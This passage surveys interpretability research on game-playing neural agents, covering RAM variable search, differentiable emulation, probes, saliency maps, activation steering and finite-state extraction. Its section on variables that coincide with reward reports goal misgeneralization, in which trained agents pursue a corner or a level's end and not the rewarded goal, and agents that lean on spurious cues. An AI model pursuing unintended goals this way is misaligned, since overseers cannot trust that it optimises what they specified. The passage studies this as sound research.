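The trace also shows that RAM doesn't hold all of the game's state. The TIA keeps the sprite's position in its own counter, and 15 other bits record which pairs of objects have overlapped since the program last cleared those bits. A program could even omit the byte at address 90 and shift the sprite with HMP0 and HMOVE whenever the player pushes the joystick. The horizontal position would then exist only in the TIA. Even so, the networks in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) learn to play from the RAM bytes, with or without the screen.

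### Finding a variable in memory

Players who wanted extra lives worked out long ago how to find a variable without reading the program. *Stella's Integrated Debugger*, a manual page for the Atari emulator Stella, gives an example with the tank game Battlezone. The player starts with five lives, pauses the game and searches RAM for the value 5. Two bytes match, at addresses a5 and ba. The player then loses a life and checks both bytes again, and only ba now contains 4.

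Two searches can rule out most of the Atari's 128 bytes. If the other 127 bytes held independent random values, an average of about 0.5 bytes would match the first search by chance, and about 0.002 would match both. But real bytes are not random, since small numbers are common and a program may keep two copies of the same count. Some games also store one more or one less than the number of lives shown on the screen, so it can be safer to search for a change than for a value. MAME's *Cheat Debugger Commands* gives an example from the arcade game Raiden, in which a search for locations that fell by 1 after a lost life finds 12, and only one remains after another lost life.

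A character's position is harder to find, since the player doesn't know what number to expect. TASVideos, a site about speedruns made with emulators, recommends searching Super Mario Bros. for bytes that stay the same while Mario stands still and change when he moves, which leaves about 20 candidates. Another TASVideos page suggests moving right for six frames and keeping only the bytes that changed exactly six times.

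A byte found by a search has passed only the first of the four tests, since it could be a display copy or a value that only changes along with Mario, such as the scroll position of the level. Overwriting the byte tests whether the game uses it. MAME can turn a search result into a cheat, labeled "Possibility 1", that puts the starting value, 3, back into the candidate byte while the game runs. If the player then never runs out of lives, the game uses that byte.

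Stella can also help with the third test, which concerns the rule that updates the variable. A "trap" stops the game whenever the program writes to a chosen address. A trap on Battlezone's byte ba should stop the game just after the instruction that takes away a life, and the user can then read the surrounding code to see what caused the loss. Stella records which bytes of ROM the processor has run as instructions and which it has sent to the graphics registers. Its labels for the other bytes are guesses, so code for situations that haven't come up yet stays uncertain.

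### Recovering rules and maps automatically

All this takes a person who knows what to look for. In 2016 Tom Murphy automated part of it for games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a later console. According to *CHARDA* (Summerville, Osborn and Mateas, 2017), his program experimented with RAM to find which locations affect a character's position on the screen, then used those locations to test, for example, whether the character falls under gravity.

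CHARDA is a method for recovering the rules of movement from play alone. Summerville and colleagues replayed 63 seconds of Super Mario Bros. in an emulator, read Mario's position from the simulated graphics hardware 60 times a second, and recorded button presses and collisions. The method cuts the recording into stretches with constant acceleration, merges similar stretches into "modes" such as jumping or falling, and searches for the event that triggers each change of mode. It gives priority to button presses and collisions as triggers because the direction of causation is known for those events.

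They compared the result with a description of Mario's jump that a fan worked out from the program code. Speeds are in pixels per frame, with upward motion positive, and CHARDA's values are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | In the program | Recovered by CHARDA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at take-off | 4, 4 or 5 | 3.97 to 4.10 |
| Acceleration while rising | −0.125, −0.121 or −0.156 | −0.140 to −0.131 |
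| Releasing the button | Caps the speed at 3 | Resets the speed to between 2.10 and 2.54 and strengthens gravity |
| Acceleration while falling | −0.438, −0.375 or −0.563 | −0.373 to −0.359 |
| Fastest fall | −4 | −4.15 to −4.06 |

The program uses one of three versions of the jump, depending on how fast Mario is running at take-off. If the versions are counted separately, there are 22 modes, and CHARDA found 7. If they count as one, it found 7 of 8 and missed only the difference between hitting something hard and something soft from below.

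So CHARDA recovered the outline of the update rule and lost the place where it branches. Summerville and colleagues can say why. The first stage had in fact found separate take-off speeds of 4 and 5, but the method chooses between models by minimising

$$-\log \mathcal{L} + k\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log n\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the model, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of data points. Merging two jumps makes the fit worse but saves parameters, and here the saving was larger. Even with the jumps kept apart, CHARDA could not have stated the condition for choosing between them, since horizontal speed was not on its list of possible triggers.

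The same group's other program, Mappy, recovers the layout of the game world from a game program and a recording of someone's button presses (Osborn, Summerville and Mateas, 2017, *Automatic Mapping of NES Games with Mappy*). The NES has a graphics chip with its own memory for background tiles, so Mappy can read the tiles directly and add them to a map as the screen scrolls. Many games never hold the whole level in memory in the form the player sees, because they unpack it slice by slice as the character advances, so Mappy couldn't simply copy a finished map.

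Mappy must also detect when the player enters a new room. In The Legend of Zelda, the screen slides across and the buttons stop working for a moment. To detect this, Mappy saves the game, tries seven buttons, runs each version three frames ahead and compares the resulting screens with the recording. If none of the buttons makes a difference, the player has no control. If the loss of control lasts long enough and the screen scrolls far enough during it, Mappy starts a new room. Mappy also treats a sudden change of the whole screen as a new room, which causes false alarms in levels where the lights go out.

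Mappy's weak point is identifying when two rooms are the same. It treats every transition as leading to a new room, then suggests which rooms might be the same, and a person decides. It splits the first level of Super Mario Bros. into three rooms because the player went down a pipe into a bonus room and came up further along. Merging all rooms that look alike would not be safe, since Zelda has different rooms with identical tiles. Such rooms give the same observation but are different states, and only the program's memory or more play can distinguish them.

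Osborn and colleagues also distinguish a "true" map, which is faithful to the code, from a "reasonable" one, which matches what players expect. They ran Mappy on a Zelda speedrun whose player used glitches to leave a screen on one side and re-enter it from the other. The resulting map is strange, but the program does allow those moves. A network trained on the game might also learn to exploit such glitches, so researchers should check an account of its play against the true map.

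Mappy and CHARDA describe what the game does but don't identify which bytes produce that behavior. Tracing a pixel back to the bytes that determine it is a separate problem.

### An emulator with gradients

One way to trace the data flow is to change each byte in turn and rerun the game, which takes thousands of runs to cover both the RAM and the ROM. Neural networks allow a shortcut through the gradient, the list of rates at which an output would change if each input increased slightly. One backward pass through the calculation gives all of these rates. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, but these methods don't work on an ordinary emulator, because a program consists largely of all-or-nothing choices, whose gradients are zero or undefined.

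In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rewrote an Atari emulator so that gradients can pass through it. They wanted a complicated but fully known system on which people could check whether an attribution is correct. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip had known ground truth but no gradients.

Reading memory is the easiest operation to convert. Take a memory of four bytes, $r = (12, 7, 200, 45)$, with addresses counted from 0. To read address 2, the emulator multiplies the memory by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 at the chosen address and 0 everywhere else:

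$$\mathrm{peek}(r, 2) = 0\cdot 12 + 0\cdot 7 + 1\cdot 200 + 0\cdot 45 = 200$$

The result is the same as for an ordinary read, but it is now computed as a weighted sum. Its gradient with respect to the four bytes is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, so increasing the byte at address 2 by 1 increases the result by 1, and changing the other bytes has no effect. If the program then adds 5 and uses the sum as a colour, the colour's gradient is still nonzero only at address 2. The same method works for ROM, so the colour of a pixel can be traced to the cartridge byte responsible for it.

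Branches are harder. A branch instruction tests a one-bit flag and, if the condition holds, skips $\delta$ bytes ahead in the program. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the condition holds and $-1$ if it doesn't. The softened version skips a fraction $g$ of the distance:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha z}}, \qquad \mathrm{pc}_{\mathrm{soft}} = \mathrm{pc}_{\mathrm{next}} + g\,\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{pc}$ is the address of the instruction to run next, $\mathrm{pc}_{\mathrm{next}}$ is its value if the program doesn't skip, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the choice is. With $\alpha = 2$, $z = 1$ and $\delta = 20$, the fraction is 0.88, so the program would skip 17.6 bytes. A processor can't use that result, because $\mathrm{pc}$ must be the exact address of an instruction.

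The straight-through estimator solves this by using one value to run the program and another to compute the gradient:

$$\mathrm{STE} = \mathrm{soft} + \mathrm{sg}(\mathrm{hard} - \mathrm{soft})$$

The function sg, for stop-gradient, returns its argument unchanged, but the backward pass treats the result as a constant. In the example, the forward value is $17.6 + (20 - 17.6) = 20$, the correct skip. The gradient comes only from the first term, and with respect to $z$ it is $\alpha\,g(1-g)\,\delta$, or about 4.2. The real branch has no useful gradient.

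Processors also have to choose which of 256 possible instruction codes to carry out. Maier and colleagues describe a softened version of this choice, but their emulator uses the ordinary switch when it runs.

The soft emulator therefore computes exactly what the hard one does. Each operation returns the same number in both modes, so if both start an instruction in the same state, they finish it in the same state, and they still match after any number of instructions. Rounding doesn't cause any difference, because 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, and no value in the console gets that large.

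This proof compares two modes of one emulator, so it doesn't show whether the emulator behaves like the original. Maier and colleagues tested that against XITARI, the emulator that DeepMind released with its early Atari-playing network. They wrote two versions in different programming languages, and both matched XITARI in every byte of RAM and every pixel tested on all 64 games. After the start-up sequence, the test covered 30 frames of RAM (half a second of play) with no joystick input and 60 frames of screen (one second) with a fixed series of actions. It would have missed a mistake that appears only on the third level of a game. Coding agents wrote large parts of both versions, so a longer comparison would be worthwhile.

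The test uncovered a fault in XITARI. One game's demonstration mode takes its random numbers from extra RAM on the cartridge, which the program never initialises, and XITARI filled that RAM differently on every run. The pictures therefore differed between runs even though all 128 bytes of console RAM matched, so this game, at least, keeps some of its state outside those 128 bytes.

### What the softening does to the gradient

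A surrogate gradient is the gradient of a softened copy of an operation, not of the operation that actually ran. Its size depends partly on how the researcher did the softening. Maier and colleagues placed a sprite using a soft branch with $z = 0.25$ and varied the sharpness, $\alpha$. With the peak gradient at $\alpha = 6$ scaled to 1, the peak was 0.53 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.15 at $\alpha = 20$, although the picture on the screen was the same each time. The size of such a gradient therefore doesn't measure how much a byte actually matters, though its sign and its place on the screen may still be right.

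They also tried running the softened values themselves, without the straight-through correction. In this version, a read blends in the neighbouring bytes, with weights proportional to $e^{-|k|/T}$ for a byte $k$ places away, and then rounds the result. For the four-byte memory above, reading address 2 at a temperature $T$ of 0.14 gives 199.73, which rounds to the correct 200. At $T = 0.20$ it gives 197.68, which rounds to 198. This version has the benefit of giving the address itself a gradient.

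No byte can shift a read enough to make it round incorrectly if $T$ is at most 0.14, and no branch goes wrong if $\alpha$ is at least 6. With $T = 0.14$ and $\alpha = 6$, Space Invaders ran for 3,000 instructions without deviation. It first went wrong at instruction 1,216 when $\alpha$ was lowered to 5, and at instruction 2 when $T$ was raised to 0.18. Some errors were easy to overlook. At $\alpha = 5.5$ and $T = 0.145$, the game remained recognisable but a column of invaders was missing because one sprite position was wrong. In another run, the game played perfectly for about 40 seconds before the first bad read, which is another reason to test for more than a second.

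### The vanishing joystick gradient

Maier and colleagues then tested whether the joystick moves the cannon in Space Invaders, which it obviously does. They ran the original program to 35 seconds after start-up and computed the gradient of the screen with respect to pushing right. It was zero at every pixel. Read literally, this attribution would mean that the joystick has no effect on the picture.

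The reason is the step from position to pixels. The gradient can pass through the contents of a sprite, such as its colour, but not through its column, which is a whole number that selects where the sprite goes. The straight-through correction for branches doesn't help here, and neither do the one-hot reads, because they have a gradient for the bytes in memory but none for the address.

To restore the gradient they let the sprite sit between two columns. Imagine a sprite one pixel wide at position 60.25. A simple blending rule gives column 60 a brightness of 0.75 and column 61 a brightness of 0.25. If the position increases slightly, column 60 gets darker and column 61 brighter by the same amount, so the gradients are $-1$ and $+1$. With this differentiable sampler in place, all of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon, along the edges that change when it moves. They also computed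 the reverse, how strongly each joystick direction contributes to moving the cannon right:

| Joystick direction | With the sampler | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +35.7 | 0 |
| Left | −35.7 | 0 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

The signs are correct and so are the zeros for up and down. The 35.7 has no obvious meaning in pixels.

This example clearly shows that a gradient can be zero even when the input affects the output. It is less useful for discovering how a program works, because Maier and colleagues already knew that the position index was blocking the gradient and put the sampler there. Someone studying an unfamiliar program might conclude from the zero gradient that the button has no effect, whereas pressing it in an ordinary emulator and comparing two screenshots would immediately show that it does. Gradients become worthwhile when there are thousands of bytes to compare. When thousands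 of games run in parallel on a graphics card, the backward pass adds only about 5 per cent to the running time.

Maier and colleagues don't rank attribution methods. They also studied no learned agent, so the gradients explain the console and its program rather than a player's decisions. They propose doing both in future work, but no follow-up seems to have appeared by October 2026.

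## Do agents that see only the screen represent the program's variables?

Researchers can use the RAM of an emulated game to check what a network that sees only the screen has represented, but someone first has to work out what each byte means. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, did this for 22 games and released the labels as AtariARI. They labelled 308 variables using annotated disassemblies, which are listings of a program's instructions. Pong's six variables are the heights of the two paddles, the two coordinates of the ball and the two scores. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, has 35, most of which record whether a particular brick is still there.

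### Which variables a probe can read

Anand and colleagues used the labels mainly to compare ways of training an encoder, a convolutional network that compresses each screen to 256 numbers and doesn't play. They froze each trained encoder and fitted one linear probe per variable to predict which of the 256 possible byte values the variable held. They trained the probes on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. This scoring is harsh for positions, because a guess one pixel off counts as just as wrong as a guess on the other side of the screen.

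The table gives averages over the 22 games, on frames from random play. ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues' own method, trains the encoder to compare patches of the screen and recognise which of several frames comes directly after a given one. The last column gives results for an encoder trained on the labels themselves, as an estimate of the best possible result.

| Type of variable | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained encoder | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
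|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, missiles and other small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects, such as enemies | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects were the hardest to read, even for the encoder trained on the labels. Displays were the easiest, but much of that success did not come from training, since an untrained encoder already reached 0.58 on them.

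The variables an encoder represents also depend on what its training task requires. Boxing shows a clock, which is enough to tell which of two frames came later. An older method that, like ST-DIM, learns to recognise later frames scored 0.79 on the clock but no more than 0.19 on any coordinate of the two boxers. ST-DIM has to match individual patches, most of which don't contain the clock, and it scored between 0.37 and 0.56 on the coordinates.

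### A perfect Pong player with a poor probe score

None of these encoders had learned to play. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed networks trained to play for 50 million steps with PPO, a standard method that adjusts a network's weights according to the rewards it receives. These networks had an average probe score of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. Training lowered the score in 20 of the 22 games. The Pong network won by the maximum margin of 21 points but had a probe score of 0.09. The only clear improvement was in Tennis, where the score rose from 0.25 to 0.66, although the Tennis network lost on average.

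Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. One possible explanation is that a player doesn't need the variables in the form the program stores them. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and the paddle at 90, or the ball is at 60 and the paddle at 50. The paddle is 10 below the ball in both cases and should make the same move. A network that kept only this difference could play well, but no probe could recover the ball's height from it, because the network would represent both positions identically. A low score on the program's variables therefore doesn't rule out that the player tracks something computed from them.

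More recent work suggests that Pong requires very little internal structure. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained players on top of convolutional layers with fixed random weights. As few as one to three of the 64 available neurons were active in Pong without randomness, compared with 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. A player with three active neurons is unlikely to represent six variables separately.

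### From bytes to objects

Knowing where a variable is stored may not be enough to interpret it. The Pong program stores the ball's position fairly directly, but in Kangaroo the byte for the player's height holds a category, and in River Raid the program computes some positions from an anchor point in a grid plus an offset. For *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) wrote code that does these calculations and turns the RAM of 44 games into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. By their count, only 16 of AtariARI's 22 games have labels for everything needed to play.

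To find the relevant bytes, they had people, random players and trained networks play while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour. They then correlated each object's properties with each of the 128 bytes of RAM. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched the picture to see which ones the game program uses. On seven games, the object lists read from RAM matched the vision program's with an average F1 of 0.94, counting detections within 5 pixels as correct. The lists still omit some things, such as the mazes of Ms. Pac-Man, which are not stored in RAM.

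Delfosse and colleagues then trained players that received only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. In eight games these players did at least as well as players trained on pixels. So object positions are enough to play those games, but this doesn't show that a pixel-trained player computes them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) has since used OCAtari to remove the background from the screens of 12 games and trained players on the resulting images.

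### The same labels on learned simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied the Atari labels to two networks that simulate a game instead of playing it. IRIS converts each screen into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next screen by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang fitted linear probes to 10,000 frames per game and scored them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. These are the best results for each network in Breakout:

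| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score are almost no evidence about the networks, since the same kind of probe can read both variables directly from the picture. The ball seems to be a better test, but the picture probe's result of −1.31 for the ball may mean that it overfitted its training frames, in which case the comparison exaggerates what the networks added. In IRIS, the part that converts the screen into symbols already reached 0.83, so most of the result was present before the transformer. Finding the ball inside a simulator is also unsurprising, since its output has to show the ball.

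Zhang also tried to test use, by pushing IRIS's activations along a probe's direction $\hat{w}$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

The larger the push $\alpha$, the more the predicted symbols changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions, but the correlations don't establish this, because a bigger push in almost any direction is likely to disturb a network more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. If the network does use them, a push along the direction for "ball further right" should make it draw the ball further right, but the measurements show only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved.

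### Blurring parts of the screen

Saliency maps take a different approach to use, by marking the parts of the screen that affect the player's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made them by blurring one small region at a time. If $I$ is the current screen, $A$ a blurred copy and $M$ a mask that is near 1 around the chosen point and fades to 0 away from it, the altered screen is

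$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The network computes a score for each action, which a last step converts into probabilities. With $\pi_u$ for the list of scores, the saliency of the point is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80-by-80 screen. They made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of future reward.

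Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are (2, 1, 0), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1, 1). The ball's saliency is $\tfrac12(1 + 0 + 1) = 1$, and the player no longer prefers to go up. Now suppose that blurring a corner changes the scores to (3, 2, 1). The corner's saliency is 1.5, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so the player behaves as before. A bright spot on such a map can therefore mark a place where blurring has no effect on play.

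The Pong player won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. While it set up this shot, the maps showed its own paddle as salient and the ball as hardly salient at all. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the player was executing a precise series of moves that worked because the game was deterministic. In Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The part of the wall where the tunnel would go became salient within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70. The researchers interpreted this as the player entering a "tunneling mode".

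They also tested the maps on a case with a known answer. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable move. A control group got random pixels in the same place. Both groups played similarly, at or above human level, but the maps showed that only the first depended on the extra pixels. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout players had the more robust strategy, the share who chose the one that relied on the hint pixels fell from 48 to 26 per cent after they saw the maps.

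As Maier and colleagues point out, Greydanus and colleagues verified the saliency only in this case, where they had planted the feature themselves. They did not verify it for the tunnel-digging plan, which nobody had planted.

### Moving the Breakout wall

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how other researchers had used such maps and found 46 claims about players' behaviour in 11 papers. Forty of the claims not only named what the player was focusing on but also proposed an explanation for it, and only three came with any further experiment.

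Atrey and colleagues argued that an explanation should predict what happens when the game state changes. Blurring pixels is a poor test of this because it produces images the game would never draw. They instead used ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets experimenters set the state directly, and trained their own agents for 40 million steps.

The tunnel's saliency depended on its position on the screen. The tunnel became less salient when the whole wall shifted left and more salient when it shifted right. Moving the ball and paddle with the wall, or mirroring the whole scene, didn't preserve the original pattern either. If a bright tunnel on the map meant that the player had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should have followed the tunnel, so the original map was poor evidence for a general concept of a tunnel. The experiment doesn't rule out that the player aims at tunnels,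 though, because it measured saliency and not where the player sent the ball.

The second experiment did measure play, in the maze game Amidar, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and ran each version for 1,000 steps. The player earned less in all four versions, usually because it died early, and did worst when the numbers were out of order. The displayed score therefore affected the player's moves, possibly because the player used the rising score to track its progress along a memorised route. But the saliency of the score barely changed, so the saliency map couldn't be used to tell whether a change to the score was harmless or damaging.

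The third experiment tested a pattern the researchers had noticed by eye, in which enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlation almost disappeared, with values between −0.06 and 0.04.

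Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. Later work has improved the maps, but the experiments are still needed. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, point out that the filters of ordinary convolutional networks overlap, so a map computed from a late layer and stretched over the screen doesn't line up with the objects. Their agent first divides the screen into patches that don't overlap and multiplies each patch's features by a learned weight, which gives an accurately placed map in all 57 Atari games they tried. A large weight shows that information from a patch reaches the later layers, but not what those layers do with it.

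### Editing a player from the inside

Two studies from before 2025, of games outside the Atari set, went further by changing the network and watching how it played. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The player runs to the right, avoids saws and moving enemies, and is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the end of the level. The researchers combined attribution with the kind of factorisation Jonas and Kording had applied to the chip. This sorted the activity of a convolutional layer into a small number of features, including some that responded to saws and others that responded to enemies.

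They then edited the network's weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. A player without the saw feature ran into saws more often, as expected if the feature carries information about saws and the player uses it. A saliency map does not provide a comparable prediction of how the player will fail.

Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In the middle of the network they found a few channels (each the output of one filter at every position) that were active where the cheese was. When they left the cheese in place and set a high activation at another square in these channels, the mouse often went towards that square. This is close to an ideal result for the second test, because the output changed as it would have if the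 cheese had moved. But they couldn't send the mouse to every square.

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) propose steering groups of players this way, for example to distribute goals among them. They also warn that no ground-truth explanations exist for trained players to check such methods against.

### Variables that coincide with reward

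The mouse had a second goal, reaching the top right corner of the maze, that wasn't part of its reward. The cheese was always near that corner during training, and when the experimenters put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so a player earns the same reward whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two goals by moving the coin, and their player often ran past it to the end.

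Hilton and colleagues' edits could show that their agent used information about saws, but not whether it was running towards the coin or the end of the level, because the coin is always at the end in ordinary levels.

Even in Pong, an agent can confuse the ball's height with the opponent's, because the built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball and the two heights are usually close. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained a small network that received six numbers instead of a screen: the heights of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The training penalised unnecessary connections, and a network with only 37 parameters still reached an average score of 21. The network was small enough to show that it relied on the opponent's position, a flaw that Delfosse and colleagues had found in earlier players. Such a player does well as long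 as the opponent follows the ball, but if the opponent stopped moving, the player would be relying on a position unrelated to the ball's. According to Delfosse and colleagues, explanation methods applied after training can fail to detect this flaw.

If a network stored the opponent's height and discarded the ball's, a probe could also miss the difference. In ordinary games the two heights are nearly equal, so a probe trained to predict the ball's height would do well, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction would move the player's paddle as expected. The network would appear to pass the first two tests for a variable it doesn't have. To find the error, the researcher would have to hold the opponent still, let the ball move, and check whether the probe's prediction still followed the ball.

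## What do agents and learned simulators keep in memory?

A player needs memory whenever the right move depends on something the current observation doesn't show. The T-Maze, one of the tasks in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), is a small example. An agent walks along a corridor to a junction, where the reward is either up or down. The starting square shows which, but the later squares show only "corridor" or "junction". The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives $-0.1$. An agent without memory can only guess, which averages $(4 - 0.1)/2 = 1.95$, while an agent that remembers a single bit can get 4 every time.

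A recurrent network has to record the bit in its hidden state at the start and preserve it through every update until the junction. A transformer can look back at the starting observation itself, but only while that observation is in the window of recent steps it receives. A window of nine steps would be too short for a corridor of ten squares. Having the past in the window may not be enough, since a transformer that receives Othello moves still has to work out the board from them.

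It isn't clear whether transformers or recurrent designs remember better. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three agents in a maze of 15 by 15 squares. TWISTER, which uses a transformer, beat the recurrent agent DreamerV3, perhaps because attention isn't biased towards recent observations. But R2I scored highest, and its layers carry a running state forward, as DreamerV3 does.

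### Looking back at old frames

*Decision Transformer Interpretability 2.0* examines a small transformer on a similar task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world games. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor and must then turn towards the matching one of two objects. The transformer has three layers and learned by imitating recorded games of a recurrent agent. Its context window covers nine time steps, with three tokens for each: the reward still to be earned, the observation and the action.

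A researcher can set the reward token to request either success or failure. The network walks to the matching object when the token is 0.9 and to the other object when the token is 0, and it needs the instruction in both cases.

Activation patching traced the instruction's path through the network. Replacing the key in the starting frame with a ball changed the difference between the scores for left and right from −0.07 to −8.3, a strong preference for right. The information passed directly from the starting frame, the only one that shows the instruction, to the current frame, from which the network predicts its action. So the network retrieves the instruction when it has to turn, rather than carrying it forward step by step. This is good evidence that the network uses the instruction, but the task can't test whether it updates what it remembers, because the instruction never changes.

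The network doesn't always act on what it has stored. In one arrangement of the objects, with the reward token at 0.9, it was unsure which way to turn. When it took its preferred actions, it turned around until it could see the instruction again, then went to the correct object. With the token at 0, it turned to the wrong object 88 per cent of the time in the same arrangement, which it could hardly have done without remembering the instruction. The post's author doesn't claim to understand the model yet.

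VPT, a network with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft, receives only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Making a diamond pickaxe takes it 3 to 10 minutes, and it succeeds in about 2 per cent of episodes. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) plots its attention weights, which set how much each past frame contributes to the current computation. The last three or four frames always received weight, and so did a few earlier ones. One of these earlier frames showed a block of dirt that VPT had just destroyed, and another showed the message that appears after the player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues speculate that such frames help the network recognise which stage of the task it has reached.

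VPT may not need to remember much, because the screen shows its progress. For example, a stone pickaxe in the row of items at the bottom shows how far the player has got. Jucys and colleagues doubt that one frame is always enough, since VPT also copes when an item is in a part of the inventory that only the menu shows. But in one of their experiments, they gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode, and the inventory was usually enough for it to take the next step. On the first try, VPT picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. They needed over 500 more episodes to see this again, and in most of the others VPT used the logs and carried on with the task, even though it had no memory of chopping trees.

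The attention weights show only where information could have come from. When Jucys and colleagues ablated the output of a single attention head (one of 64 units that separately retrieve earlier information), VPT's actions changed only when its choice of action was already uncertain.

### Turning a recurrent player into a finite-state machine

A recurrent network has no stored frames to look back at, because its hidden state mixes the whole past into one vector. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried to replace that vector with a short list of distinct states. Their method works like this:

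1. Run the trained player and record its hidden states, along with the features that its convolutional layers extract from each screen.
2. Train two small networks, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Each squeezes its vector through units that can output only −1, 0 or 1, and then rebuilds the original.
3. Insert both into the player, so that everything it sees and remembers passes through these units. If the score drops, train the result to match the original player's action probabilities.
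4. Run the modified player and give each combination of unit values a number. Record the action that goes with each state, and which state follows after each observation.
5. Merge states that lead to the same behaviour.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite set of states that each have an action attached. A table $\Delta$ gives the next state:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = \Delta(\hat{h}_t, \hat{o}_t)$$

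where $\hat{h}_t$ is the present state and $\hat{o}_t$ the simplified observation.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on artificial tasks for which they already knew the smallest possible machine. In one task, the player could choose each action from the current observation alone. In another, the observations were useless and the player had to count steps. A third required both. They ran each task with four bottleneck sizes and recovered the exact machine in 11 of the 12 runs.

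They then applied it to six Atari games. The table shows the best-scoring version for each game.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | What the merged machine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | Screen only |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | Neither (always goes up) |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | Memory only |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | Both |
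| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | Both |

In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall. The Breakout machine lost points because it had no good record of this rare event and never pressed the button. An account that reproduces ordinary play can still fail the completeness test at a single unusual moment.

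The Pong result is puzzling because this player receives one frame at a time and should need memory to determine which way the ball is moving.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states had obscured how such machines work, because frames from quite different moments of a game ended up in the same state. So they kept the unmerged machines and simplified only the diagrams, for example by replacing an unbranched run of states with a single arrow. This left the decision points, the states where the screen determines what happens next.

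In one Pong machine, a single decision point remained, and the player passed it once in every round. The frames that led to different branches were almost identical, differing only in the ball's starting position, which changes very slightly between odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues removed all branches but one, the machine still won 21–0.

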